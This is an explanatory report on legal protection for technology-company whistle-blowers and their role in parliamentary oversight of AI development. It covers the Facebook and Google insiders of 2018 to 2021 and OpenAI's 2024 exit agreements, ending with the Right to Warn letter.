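# Legal protection for technology-company whistle-blowers and their role in parliamentary oversight of AI development

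## How whistle-blower law works and why legislatures need insiders

A whistle-blower is a current or former worker who passes on inside information about wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Whistle-blower laws forbid employers to punish such workers if the report meets certain conditions. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have become a difficult case for these laws. Many of the people who best understand the most capable AI systems work for a few private firms, and legislatures that want to regulate those firms have few ways to learn what happens inside them. "Legislature" or "parliament" here means any elected body that can hold an inquiry, from the US Congress and the European Parliament to a state assembly or a city council.

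### What a committee can do

Legislatures do most of their inquiring through committees, which can invite or summon witnesses, demand documents and publish what they find. In the United States, these powers extend to private companies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a committee usually starts with a voluntary request, which often brings at least part of the material. If that fails, it can issue a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Committee staff can also take a deposition, a sworn interview in private, to avoid a long public hearing with a witness who turns out not to have the facts. Lying to the committee in a deposition is a crime.

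Subpoenas can be hard to enforce, however. Wilfully defying one is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, but the executive branch controls the prosecution, and a conviction does not necessarily get Congress the information. A civil lawsuit may, since a judge can order the witness to comply, but the committee must first win the case, and the witness can raise any objection that might excuse the refusal.

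British committees are in an even weaker position. They have an old power to "send for persons, papers and records", but Jones and Ludlam, in *Corporate witnesses and the risks of refusal*, doubt that Parliament could still fine or imprison anyone who ignored it. Their main example is Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign in the Brexit referendum, who refused to give evidence to an inquiry into disinformation. The House of Commons formally admonished him in April 2019. Less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief adviser. The power also covers only witnesses who are in the UK, as Hannah White of the Institute for Government explains, which is a serious limit when most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in California.

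The Commons Committee of Privileges' *Privileges Committee publish further report on select committee powers following consultation* (2022) describes a draft bill under which a person who ignored a summons without reasonable excuse could go to prison for up to six months. No government has taken it forward. The bill would punish only a failure to attend or to produce papers, so a witness could still attend and say very little. In January 2025 a representative of the clothing company Shein answered so few of a select committee's questions about labour conditions that its chair told the company it had given members "almost zero confidence in the integrity of your supply chains". Other witnesses have deliberately misled committees, and the Commons admonished two people for this in 2016, according to the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament.

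A select committee can publish only what it finds out, but publication is probably the power that companies fear most. A company cannot appeal against a committee's report or challenge its conclusions in the British courts, and Jones and Ludlam advise executives that the damage to reputation can easily exceed any legal penalty.

### Why staff know more than committees

A committee can demand a document only if it has some reason to think the document exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, concludes that frontier AI companies, the ones that train the most capable general models, hold the fullest information about what those models can do and what risks they carry. Most of what outsiders learn about a developer's practices comes from the developer, which publishes it by choice, by industry custom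 or because a law requires it. A 2024 transparency index gave the major developers an average score of 31% for what they disclosed about their measures against risk. The companies have since published more in some areas, but a company can still publish a safety policy and then release a model without following it, and outsiders could not tell this from reading the policy.

A company's public account of an AI release may include test scores. Staff will also know which tests the company ran but left out, and whether anyone argued for a delay. They may know how much money and computing time the safety team requested and how much it received. A parliamentary committee might want this information, but companies have to publish little of it. Tests by outside firms are of limited help, because the public often cannot tell how long the testers had with the model, who paid them, or what their contracts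 allowed them to reveal.

Other industries show how long such a gap can last. Bommasani and colleagues point to ExxonMobil, whose researchers modelled global warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83% while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, a paper from several advocacy groups, list further causes of the gap in AI: the speed of progress, the difficulty of explaining a model's output, the shortage of technically qualified people in government, and a lack of trust between Washington and Silicon Valley. They add that companies have a legitimate reason for secrecy because models are cheap to steal.

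In a 1984 article, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two kinds of legislative oversight, "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, a committee inspects a sample of activities on its own initiative, as Congress does in its yearly budget hearings. A fire alarm is a set of rules and procedures that lets other people detect a problem and bring it to the legislature. In 2014, for instance, Congress investigated and passed a law after journalists and an inspector general reported that veterans had died while waiting for hospital care. The theory was about government agencies, but it fits private companies well enough, and whistle-blower protection is one of the rules that make a fire alarm work.

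*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from two organisations that campaign on AI risk, cites a finding that whistle-blowers expose 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. These figures do not transfer directly to AI, because fraud is a crime with a money trail and a worker who finds it usually recognises it. A decision to release a risky model may look like poor judgement to one engineer and an acceptable trade-off to another. The case for protecting AI staff therefore rests less on the fraud statistics than on the lack of anyone else who could raise the alarm.

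### The parts of a whistle-blower law

A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields. Retaliation is harm that an employer does to a worker because of such a report, including dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or the loss of shares. Whether a report is protected depends on who made it, what it was about, who received it and how good the worker's grounds were. How much the protection helps in practice depends on the remedy and the rules of proof.

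Some statutes cover only employees, defined to exclude independent contractors and volunteers. This matters in AI because outside contractors do much of the testing and auditing, and so are likely to come across dangerous results. The drawback of wider coverage is that a developer may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for people who are not on its staff. Even employees may lack protection if reporting dangers is a routine part of their job, as it is for safety researchers, because an employer can argue that the statute was never meant to cover ordinary work. Ganz and Koch want the law to rule out this argument.

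Wilson and colleagues distinguish three reporting channels, or routes a report can take: inside the company, to a public authority, and to the public, usually through the press. Protection generally weakens from the first to the last. Even Ganz and Koch, who want far stronger laws, advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States, because American law has no precedent for it. A legislature does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it is a public body but neither the worker's employer nor a regulator. Whether a worker can safely talk to one therefore depends on the wording of each statute.

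Trade secret law limits whistle-blowers further. Since 2016 the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The restriction has a sound purpose, because if a statute protected every disclosure about AI models, a company could hire a rival's engineers to obtain its methods, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out. A public description of a dangerous capability might also help someone to reproduce it.

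Few statutes require the whistle-blower to be right. The usual standard is reasonable belief, meaning that a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed the same thing in the same circumstances. Without such a standard, a worker would have to prove the danger before reporting it, even though an investigation is often needed to find that proof.

A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue the employer or complain to a government agency, and can win money or get the old job back. Delay can make these remedies much less valuable. Federal officials took nearly four years to finish an investigation prompted by John Barnett, a whistle-blower at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. Ganz and Koch therefore ask for double back pay and for court orders that take effect early in a case and stay in force during an appeal.

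The burden of proof often decides whistle-blower cases. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer a month after she reports a danger, and blames budget cuts. Under the two-step rule that Ganz and Koch favour, she must first show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company, which has the emails and budget papers, must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

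All of these provisions protect the worker, but at best they return her to roughly where she stood before she spoke. A reward, by contrast, pays for information whether or not the employer retaliates. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, a person can receive money if their original information leads to a successful enforcement action over financial misconduct. Some campaigners now want a similar programme for AI.

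### How contracts and shares keep workers quiet

Workers whom the law would protect may still stay silent, often because of a contract. A non-disclosure agreement forbids them to reveal confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that uses only public facts. American courts usually hold adults to the contracts they sign. They sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a genuine whistle-blower, but a worker cannot know in advance whether a court will do so. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this uncertainty can deter workers even when the agreement would fail in court. In the 2024 Right to Warn letter, staff of AI companies made a similar complaint about confidentiality terms. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee knew of no government channel for whistle-blowers and believed that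 using one would have broken the agreements they had signed.

Many employment contracts also require disputes to go to private arbitration, where an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury and the hearing is normally closed. Colleagues with the same concern, and legislators who might have followed the case, may therefore never hear of it. A statute can prevent this by stating that no agreement can waive its protections. The US law that protects people who report securities fraud has such a clause, which expressly covers arbitration agreements.

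AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares or similar rights that vest, or become the worker's own, over several years. A worker who loses the job usually loses whatever has not yet vested. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put the median total pay of engineers at the AI company Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000. Existing statutes do not explicitly mention shares. Courts would probably count them as part of the loss, but a worker deciding whether to speak must risk several years' worth of shares without being certain of that. Staff from abroad may risk their visas as well.

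### Dangers that break no law

A more basic difficulty is that most whistle-blower statutes protect reports of lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI staff break no law. California's general whistle-blower statute, which applies to most of the people who build frontier models, has this limit. If a company made safety promises and broke them, workers can sometimes present a danger as a fraud on investors. But, as Wilson and colleagues observe, staff at a company that promised nothing would not have even that argument. A few states have a broader rule. Illinois protects any employee who believes in good faith that the employer's activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety, whether or not it is illegal.

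Whistle-blower laws differ in whom they cover, what those people may disclose, to whom they may disclose it, and what remedy they have if the company retaliates.

In an invented case, an outside tester on contract to an AI company learns that the company released a model despite a dangerous test result. The company broke no law, but the tester wants to tell a committee of the legislature. Almost every element of this case fits an ordinary whistle-blower statute badly. The tester is not an employee, there is no offence to report, and the committee is neither the company nor a regulator. The standard remedy, a right to return to the job, means little to someone whose contract was about to end. The British, Australian, European and Californian laws examined below, and the bill before the US Congress, must each settle the same four questions about this tester.

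## Facebook and Google insiders and the legislatures, 2018 to 2021

Between 2018 and 2021, former technology workers became regular witnesses before legislatures. Christopher Wylie was the first to draw wide attention. He had been research director of SCL Group, the British parent of Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that sold voter targeting to political campaigns. In March 2018 newspapers in London and New York reported, with his help, that the consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their consent. A personality quiz had collected the data from the people who took it and from their Facebook friends. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

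### Christopher Wylie and Cambridge Analytica

On 27 March 2018 Wylie gave evidence to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, which was already investigating disinformation. According to his testimony, published in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), he told Alexander Nix, who ran the business, in July 2014 that he wanted to stop working for it. Soon after he left, the company's lawyers threatened him and he signed a confidentiality undertaking. If he broke it, he said, he could be "sued into oblivion" by Robert Mercer, the American investor who owned most of Cambridge Analytica. From early 2017 he was an anonymous source for Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist at The Guardian, while he looked for a legal position that would let him speak openly. Before going public he also went to the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. He went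 to the committee last and gave it several folders of documents.

When the committee questioned Nix a month earlier, he had said that the company held no Facebook data. According to Channel 4 News' *Whistleblower accuses pro-Leave groups of cheating in referendum* (2018), Wylie accused Nix of lying to the committee and claimed that Brexit campaigners had cheated in the 2016 referendum. Cambridge Analytica and Vote Leave denied any wrongdoing.

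Wylie could describe the ownership, contracts and staff of Cambridge Analytica at first hand because he had helped to set it up, but he knew much less directly about its effect on elections. Silicon Republic's *Cambridge Analytica whistleblower says data targeting caused Brexit* reported that his claims about campaign spending led to an emergency debate in the Commons. The Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave that July for breaking the spending rules. But in 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office concluded that Cambridge Analytica had done no work on the referendum beyond some early talks with the UK Independence Party. When an MP pressed Wylie about the death of a colleague, he repeated rumours while warning that they were speculation. A court would probably have excluded them, but a committee has no rule against hearing them, and they went into the public record.

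Cambridge Analytica closed in May 2018. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' data. Facebook suspended Wylie's account as the story broke. The committee also wanted to question Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, but he declined and offered one of two deputies. British MPs could hear from people who had left the industry, including Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook operations manager who had appeared six days before Wylie, but they could not make Zuckerberg answer their questions.

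### What Frances Haugen copied

Damian Collins, the Conservative MP who chaired Wylie's hearing, also chaired the committee of both Houses of Parliament that took evidence on the government's draft Online Safety Bill in October 2021. Its best-known witness was Frances Haugen, who had worked at Google and Pinterest before joining Facebook, where she worked on political misinformation and later counterespionage. She told the committee that when she had concerns about national security, she had no idea whom to tell. The company had dissolved her old team, which dealt with threats to elections and civic life, and she did not trust her managers to act. She said that a bus driver in the United States would have had a government telephone number on the break room wall.

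As Silicon UK's *Facebook Making Online Hate Worse, Whistleblower Tells MPs* recounts, Haugen secretly copied internal research before she left Facebook. She gave it first to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing in September 2021. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, and passed redacted copies of the documents to Congress. In the complaints, they argued that Facebook had misled investors because its public statements did not match its own research, not that it had broken a law on child safety or hate speech.

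She explained the limits of this route in London. According to the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), she said that she could use the SEC's whistle-blower protections because Facebook was a public company, and that she would have had no avenue at all at TikTok, a private one. This overstates the difference a little, since American securities law also forbids private companies to deceive their investors.

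Some of the documents concerned figures that Facebook had already published. The company had said that its software found about 97% of the hate speech it removed. Haugen told the committee that Facebook internally estimated that it removed only 3% to 5% of hate speech. Both figures can be true. For example, if users post 1,000 hateful messages, software catches 39 and staff remove one more after a complaint, then software accounts for 97.5% of removals while 960 messages stay up. Outsiders could see only the 97% figure. Collins concluded that a future regulator would need to know which questions to ask as well as the answers.

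Haugen also described XCheck, a programme that let about five million prominent users skip the normal safety checks. She said that Facebook had lied about it to its Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews the company's decisions on content. She believed that the company's software had labelled 76% of posts against terrorism in one Arabic dialect as terrorist material. Facebook's researchers had found that about 13% of British teenagers who had thought about killing themselves traced the wish to Instagram, which Facebook owns. Between 5.8% and 8% of 14-year-olds reported "problematic use", the company's term for something close to addiction.

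Senate staff also found in the same papers that Facebook had estimated the real ages of its teenage users and worked backwards to see how many had joined too young. In some age groups, 10% to 15% of children had been on the platform at the age of ten. A legislature that holds the documents can look for things that neither the witness nor the first journalists noticed.

### Washington, London and Brussels

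Haugen gave evidence to three legislatures in five weeks. Her first public testimony to lawmakers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen Testifies Before Parliament*, was on 5 October 2021 before the US Senate Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Product Safety, and Data Security. She told the senators that Facebook put profit ahead of safety, and asked for a specialist regulator with access to the company's data. She testified to the UK Parliament on 25 October and to the European Parliament's internal market committee on 8 November.

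Most of her testimony in London was about the product's design. Facebook ranked posts by how much reaction they were likely to provoke, and anger provokes more reaction than sympathy. Advertisers paid less for posts that drew more reaction, so an angry advertisement could cost less than a kind one. She told the MPs and peers that the company had several fixes that did not require it to judge anyone's opinions. For instance, once two people in a chain had reshared a post, Facebook could make the next person copy and paste it to share it further. She said this would reduce misinformation as much as the company's whole fact-checking programme, and would work in every language. Facebook had not done it because it would have lost about 1% of growth.

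She was careful not to claim more than she knew. Asked whether Facebook had a plan for extremist groups, she replied that she had not worked on that subject. When John Nicolson, a Scottish MP, asked whether the company was evil, and then suggested "malevolent", she said that malevolence implied intent and that she would call it negligence. This restraint made her more credible, but it also showed how much her evidence depended on the documents. She could report what the researchers had written, but she knew much less about why senior executives had rejected their proposals.

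After the Senate hearing, a Facebook spokeswoman said that Haugen had worked at the company for less than two years, had managed nobody, had never attended a decision meeting with the top executives, and had testified several times that she had not worked on the subject in question. Zuckerberg denied that the company put profit before safety. He argued that advertisers do not want their advertisements next to angry content, and that a company indifferent to harm would not have paid for the research. On Instagram, Facebook replied that for 11 of the 12 issues studied, including loneliness and sadness, teenage girls who struggled with the issue more often said that the app helped than that it hurt. Body image was the exception. On hate speech, Facebook preferred to measure the share of all views that contained any, which it put at about 0.05%.

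The figure of 0.05% describes what an average user sees, so it does not refute Haugen's estimate of 3% to 5%. She had argued that the average hides the danger. Facebook's own analysis divided the American population into 600 groups with similar interests, and 4% of the groups received 80% of the misinformation about Covid. Facebook's objection about her seniority is also weak where the documents are clear without her interpretation, though it has some force on motive. Two Facebook executives, Antigone Davis and Chris Yiu, appeared before the committee three days after Haugen, so the members could put her claims to the company directly.

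Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13 in September 2021, after the first newspaper reports. In October, to prevent leaks, it closed some internal discussion groups on safety to most staff. Its finances did not suffer in the short run. On the day Frances Haugen spoke in London, it announced a quarterly profit of $9 billion, up from $7.8 billion a year earlier (Euronews, 2021). Three days later it renamed itself Meta.

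Facebook could not dismiss Haugen because she had already left. Before the Senate hearing, the company had promised not to retaliate against her for speaking to senators. She told The New York Times that she could manage without a salary because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time, which few people in her position could count on.

### Sophie Zhang

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist, suffered greater consequences. She appeared before the same committee by video link on 18 October, a week before Haugen. Facebook had employed her to find fake accounts, mostly those used for spam. She also looked for governments that used such accounts on their own citizens, which she called moonlighting. In her testimony, published as the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021), she described thousands of fake accounts that supported the president of Honduras.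 Facebook took nine months to start an investigation and eleven and a half to remove the network, which came back at once. She had personally briefed Guy Rosen, the vice-president responsible for this work. She said everyone agreed that the situation was terrible, but nobody agreed that it deserved priority.

Near the end of Sophie Zhang's time at Facebook, managers told her to drop this work "on pain of being fired", and the company later dismissed her. Whistleblower Network News' *Facebook Whistleblower Sophie Zhang Testifies Before Parliament* records that BuzzFeed News reported on her farewell memo in September 2020. She had turned down about $64,000 in severance pay because it came with a non-disparagement agreement. Facebook disputed her account of its priorities and said it had removed more than 100 such networks.

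Zhang explained that her internal warnings had carried little weight because, as a loyal employee, she could not threaten to go to the New York Times. Most of Facebook's investigations began with complaints from outsiders, such as security services or campaign groups, who could make that threat. She also noticed that fake accounts with a direct link to a politician were harder to remove, because the staff who decided on enforcement also looked after relations with governments. This gave politicians an incentive to cheat openly.

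She told the committee that, in her experience, real people who believed misinformation spread most of it, not fake accounts as members assumed. The "Boris bots", accounts that flooded the prime minister's page with identical praise in 2019, were real Britons playing a joke. She warned that the bill, by requiring companies to report the risks they found, would give them a reason to look for fewer. She suggested that Ofcom, the communications regulator, plant banned material under controlled conditions and measure how much each platform caught. She wanted independent researchers to have access to company data, but pointed out that Aleksandr Kogan, the academic behind the Cambridge Analytica quiz, had been a university researcher too.

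### Did the testimony change the law?

Commentators often claim that Haugen's testimony changed the law in Europe and Britain. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, states that her testimony "directly shaped" the EU Digital Services Act and the UK Online Safety Act, but offers no evidence.

Haugen's disclosures cannot have prompted the European and British proposals, which were published before her documents became public. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government published its draft bill in May 2021. Both texts already required large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In early October 2021, weeks before Haugen testified in London, PoliticsHome's *The Online Safety Bill must live up to its name* called for risk assessments, safety by design and liability for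 directors. Baroness Kidron, a member of the joint committee, told Haugen that on the harms her documents "just gave evidence to what a lot of people have been saying". Kidron saw something new in how often Facebook's own staff had proposed solutions.

A weaker claim is that Haugen's evidence changed details of the British bill. The joint committee reported on 14 December 2021, and the government replied in March 2022. The table compares her requests in London with the draft bill and with what followed.

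| Haugen's request | Draft bill, May 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments that meet a set standard | Companies assess their own risks | Ofcom gains power to order fixes while a company redoes a poor assessment; its codes stay non-binding |
| Cover for harm to society | Harm to individuals only | No change |
| Cover for paid advertising | Excludes it | New duty, limited to fraudulent advertisements |
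| Cover for legal but harmful content | Covers it | Ministers simplify the duties for adults in March 2022 and drop them that November |
| Limits on resharing and rules for large groups | None | None |
| A safe route for insiders at private companies | None | Ministers promise to protect reports to Ofcom, outside the bill |

The first row is the closest match. The committee wanted Ofcom to set binding minimum standards for risk assessments, and the passages Computer Weekly quoted from the committee's report are close to what Haugen had requested. She had warned that Facebook would supply a bad assessment if the law let it. The UK Government accepted part of this in its *Government response to the Joint Committee report* (2022). It agreed that a company with a substandard assessment must deal with the missed risks while redoing the assessment. It refused to make Ofcom's codes of practice binding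 because it wanted companies to be free to protect users in other ways.

The government said it acted on advertising because it had listened to victims of online fraud, whereas Haugen's concern was that the pricing system subsidised anger. The government also brought forward criminal penalties for executives who fail to answer Ofcom's demands for information. Haugen had not asked for these, and had compared such sanctions to pouring petrol on a law because they intensify both its strengths and its flaws.

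The last row is the most clearly connected with insiders' evidence. The committee recommended legal protection for whistle-blowers who gave "clear evidence of non-compliance" with the new law to Ofcom or to a new joint committee of Parliament on digital regulation, which would also have considered whistle-blowers' testimony as part of its regular work. The UK Government accepted the protection for reports to Ofcom, through a change to a separate order on whistle-blowing, but rejected the new committee because it would duplicate existing ones. An insider with evidence about a platform would therefore be able to report to a regulator with legal protection, but the proposed protected channel to Parliament was dropped. The recommended protection would also not have helped a worker who knew of a danger that the Online Safety Act did not cover.

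The government said it had adopted 66 of the committee's recommendations, but nobody can say how many came from Haugen. She spoke at the eleventh evidence session, and campaigners, regulators and companies also made their case. Facebook argued in its written evidence that the bill should regulate systems and processes rather than individual posts, a view she partly shared. She testified again in May 2022, before the Public Bill Committee of MPs examining the bill clause by clause (*Online Safety Bill*, 2022). The bill became law in October 2023 and still defines harm as physical or psychological harm to a person. This definition leaves out the damage to democracies that she had described as her main reason for coming forward.

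Wylie probably did more than Haugen to bring about the British law. After hearing his evidence, the committee called for an independent regulator of technology companies, and the government proposed one in April 2019. The proposal was not entirely his doing, because ministers had begun consulting on internet safety in October 2017, before he went public.

When Haugen told the European Parliament that the Digital Services Act could set a standard for the world, the proposal already required the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, submit to independent audits and give data to approved researchers. During the negotiations, legislators added a ban on advertising that targets children by profiling them, and named harm to mental well-being among the risks that platforms must assess. Both additions fit her documents on Instagram, but members of the Parliament had been pressing for limits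 on targeted advertising since 2020. She may also have helped to defeat an amendment that would have exempted news publishers from platforms' moderation. She argued that disinformation campaigns would pose as news outlets, and the Parliament rejected the exemption in January 2022, though many campaign groups had also opposed it.

The two US senators who led her hearing introduced a bill on children's online safety in 2022. The Senate passed a version in July 2024, but the House of Representatives let it lapse. Congress, the first legislature to hear her and the one in Facebook's home country, had passed no comparable law by then.

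### Jack Poulson and Timnit Gebru at Google

Two people who left Google in this period reached Congress without appearing at a hearing. Jack Poulson was a research scientist at Google in August 2018, when the news site The Intercept reported that the company was secretly building a censored search engine for China, called Project Dragonfly. According to AIWI, he spent about a month asking for explanations inside the company and then resigned. In September he wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee, shortly before Google's chief privacy officer was due to testify there. His letter described a prototype that would let a Chinese partner company look up a person's searches by telephone number, and a blacklist that included the phrase "human rights". He also wrote that Google had bypassed its own privacy review.

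His letter gave the senators specific facts to ask an official witness about. The privacy officer confirmed that Dragonfly existed but said Google was not close to launching a search product in China. In July 2019 another Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project. AIWI credits Poulson's advocacy with contributing to this, which is about right, since other staff had leaked the original documents, more than a thousand employees had signed a letter of protest, and Google's privacy team had objected. Poulson gave up his job and later founded Tech Inquiry, a group that researches the industry's contracts with governments.

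Timnit Gebru's case was a dispute over research rather than a disclosure of secrets. She co-led Google's AI ethics team, and in 2020 she wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the dangers of large language models, the systems that now run chatbots. The paper argued that these models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from the text they learn from, and produce fluent writing that readers mistake for understanding. AIWI notes that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it. They asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if she was not told, she would agree a date to leave. In December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she says the company fired her.

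Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper only a day before the deadline, too late for the usual review, and that it ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. Researchers normally answer criticism like the second by revising the draft, so it does not easily explain an order to withdraw the paper.

AIWI reports that 7,000 people signed an open letter in her support. That December, nine members of Congress wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to ask about the paper and the company's research policy. AIWI says the case prompted a "formal inquiry from US Congress", which is too strong, because no committee summoned anyone or demanded documents. In February 2021 Google put a new executive in charge of its work on responsible AI and promised to change how it reviewed research and handled departures. In the same week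 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Gebru set up an independent research institute at the end of that year.

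## OpenAI's exit agreements and the Senate hearing of September 2024

When Sophie Zhang left Facebook, she gave up severance pay to keep her right to criticise the company. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing pay they had already earned, in some cases millions of dollars. It also forbade them to mention the arrangement, which stayed secret until May 2024.

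### What departing staff had to sign

OpenAI staff signed a confidentiality agreement when they joined, as most technology workers do. The main document they received when they left was a general release, a promise not to bring claims against the company. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl.

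The release contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date. Signers promised not to make derogatory statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". They also had to keep the agreement itself confidential "now and forever", and were liable for all damages OpenAI might suffer from a breach. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed.

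The threat of losing equity pressured departing employees to accept these clauses. From 2019, the exit documents required them to sign the release within 60 days to keep their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained the documents and found that employees received nothing for their silence except units they already owned. This made the agreement legally weak, because each side of a contract normally has to give something new. Lawyers later told one person who had signed that the agreement was probably unenforceable.

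Few people had time to get such advice. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another, who wanted two more weeks, was told that refusing to sign could affect their equity.

After one former employee refused the first version and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and warned instead that he could not take part in future tender offers. Because OpenAI was not listed on a stock exchange, staff could sell only in these occasional sales, which the company controlled. By excluding him, it could make his units almost worthless while truthfully stating that it had cancelled nothing. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed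 worker's units to zero and let it choose freely who could sell. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed them in April 2023.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He refused to sign the release. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was probably worth about 85% of his family's net worth. The press later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* traces the events that followed his refusal.

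Kokotajlo had no secret to reveal. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company in future, though he was not yet sure what he would say. The confidentiality agreement from his first day still bound him, so his refusal to sign the exit agreement preserved only his right to express opinions and discuss public facts.

*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) made the exit terms public on 17 May. After publication, OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. The next day Altman apologised for the provision on cancelling equity and wrote that he had not known about it.

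Piper's second article, on 22 May, compared Altman's apology with the documents he had signed. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that contained the 60-day condition. He told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. A signature does not prove that an executive read every clause, but it makes ignorance harder to believe. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated in a court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew. The declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The judge refused to accept the brief, partly because it made factual claims, and so did not rule on the accusation.

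Altman's apology dealt with the shares but did not release anyone from the promise of silence. OpenAI did that only after the second article, in a memo to former staff on 23 May, which CNBC saw. It confirmed that former staff, including Kokotajlo, would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also said it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms, dropped them from its standard exit papers, and released former staff from them unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the other person.

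### How many people the agreements bound

Scholl and his co-author estimated, from an incomplete list of former staff, that more than 500 people may have signed the exit agreements. Only five had publicly reported their release, so that figure is a minimum. Seven people in total had said publicly that the terms did not bind them, and some of these had never signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. OpenAI has not published a number.

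The wording of the release emails helps explain why so few people spoke up. OpenAI told some recipients that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all. It released others only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses, which left the secrecy clause in force. One of them realised that announcing the release would reveal the agreement, and asked the company for permission first. Another doubted that an email was enough, since the agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides.

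Scholl's list of former staff included people who had moved to senior posts at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. If any of them had signed, a former employer could in theory have sued them for criticising it, and the officials and legislators who relied on their advice would not have known of this risk. Other former staff replied that such officials rarely comment in public on a single company and were unlikely to feel constrained. They may well be right, but outsiders could not check this while the agreement was secret.

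A former employee who had moved to an AI testing organisation doubted that the non-disparagement clause was the main obstacle to criticism. This person thought ordinary confidentiality agreements mattered more, because they covered anything a worker had seen inside the company. Researchers also feared losing the companies' cooperation and wanted to be seen as neutral experts. If this is right, OpenAI's retreat on the clause did not remove the larger obstacle.

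In July 2024 it became public that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had also put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of the founders, wrote that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The Right to Warn letter

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, contacted Kokotajlo after the first Vox article and agreed to represent him and his allies without charge. On 4 June 2024 they published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Of the 13 people who signed, 11 were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed openly. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua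 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The signatories asked companies that build advanced AI to make four commitments:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
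3. They would let staff raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The fourth was the most far-reaching, but the signatories qualified it. They said staff should be free to go to the public until their company had an adequate anonymous process, and should use that process first once it existed. The letter does not define "adequate", so a company and a worker could easily disagree about whether the worker had to wait. It also does not mention legislatures among the bodies that should receive concerns, although several signatories wanted new laws and one testified to the Senate three months later.

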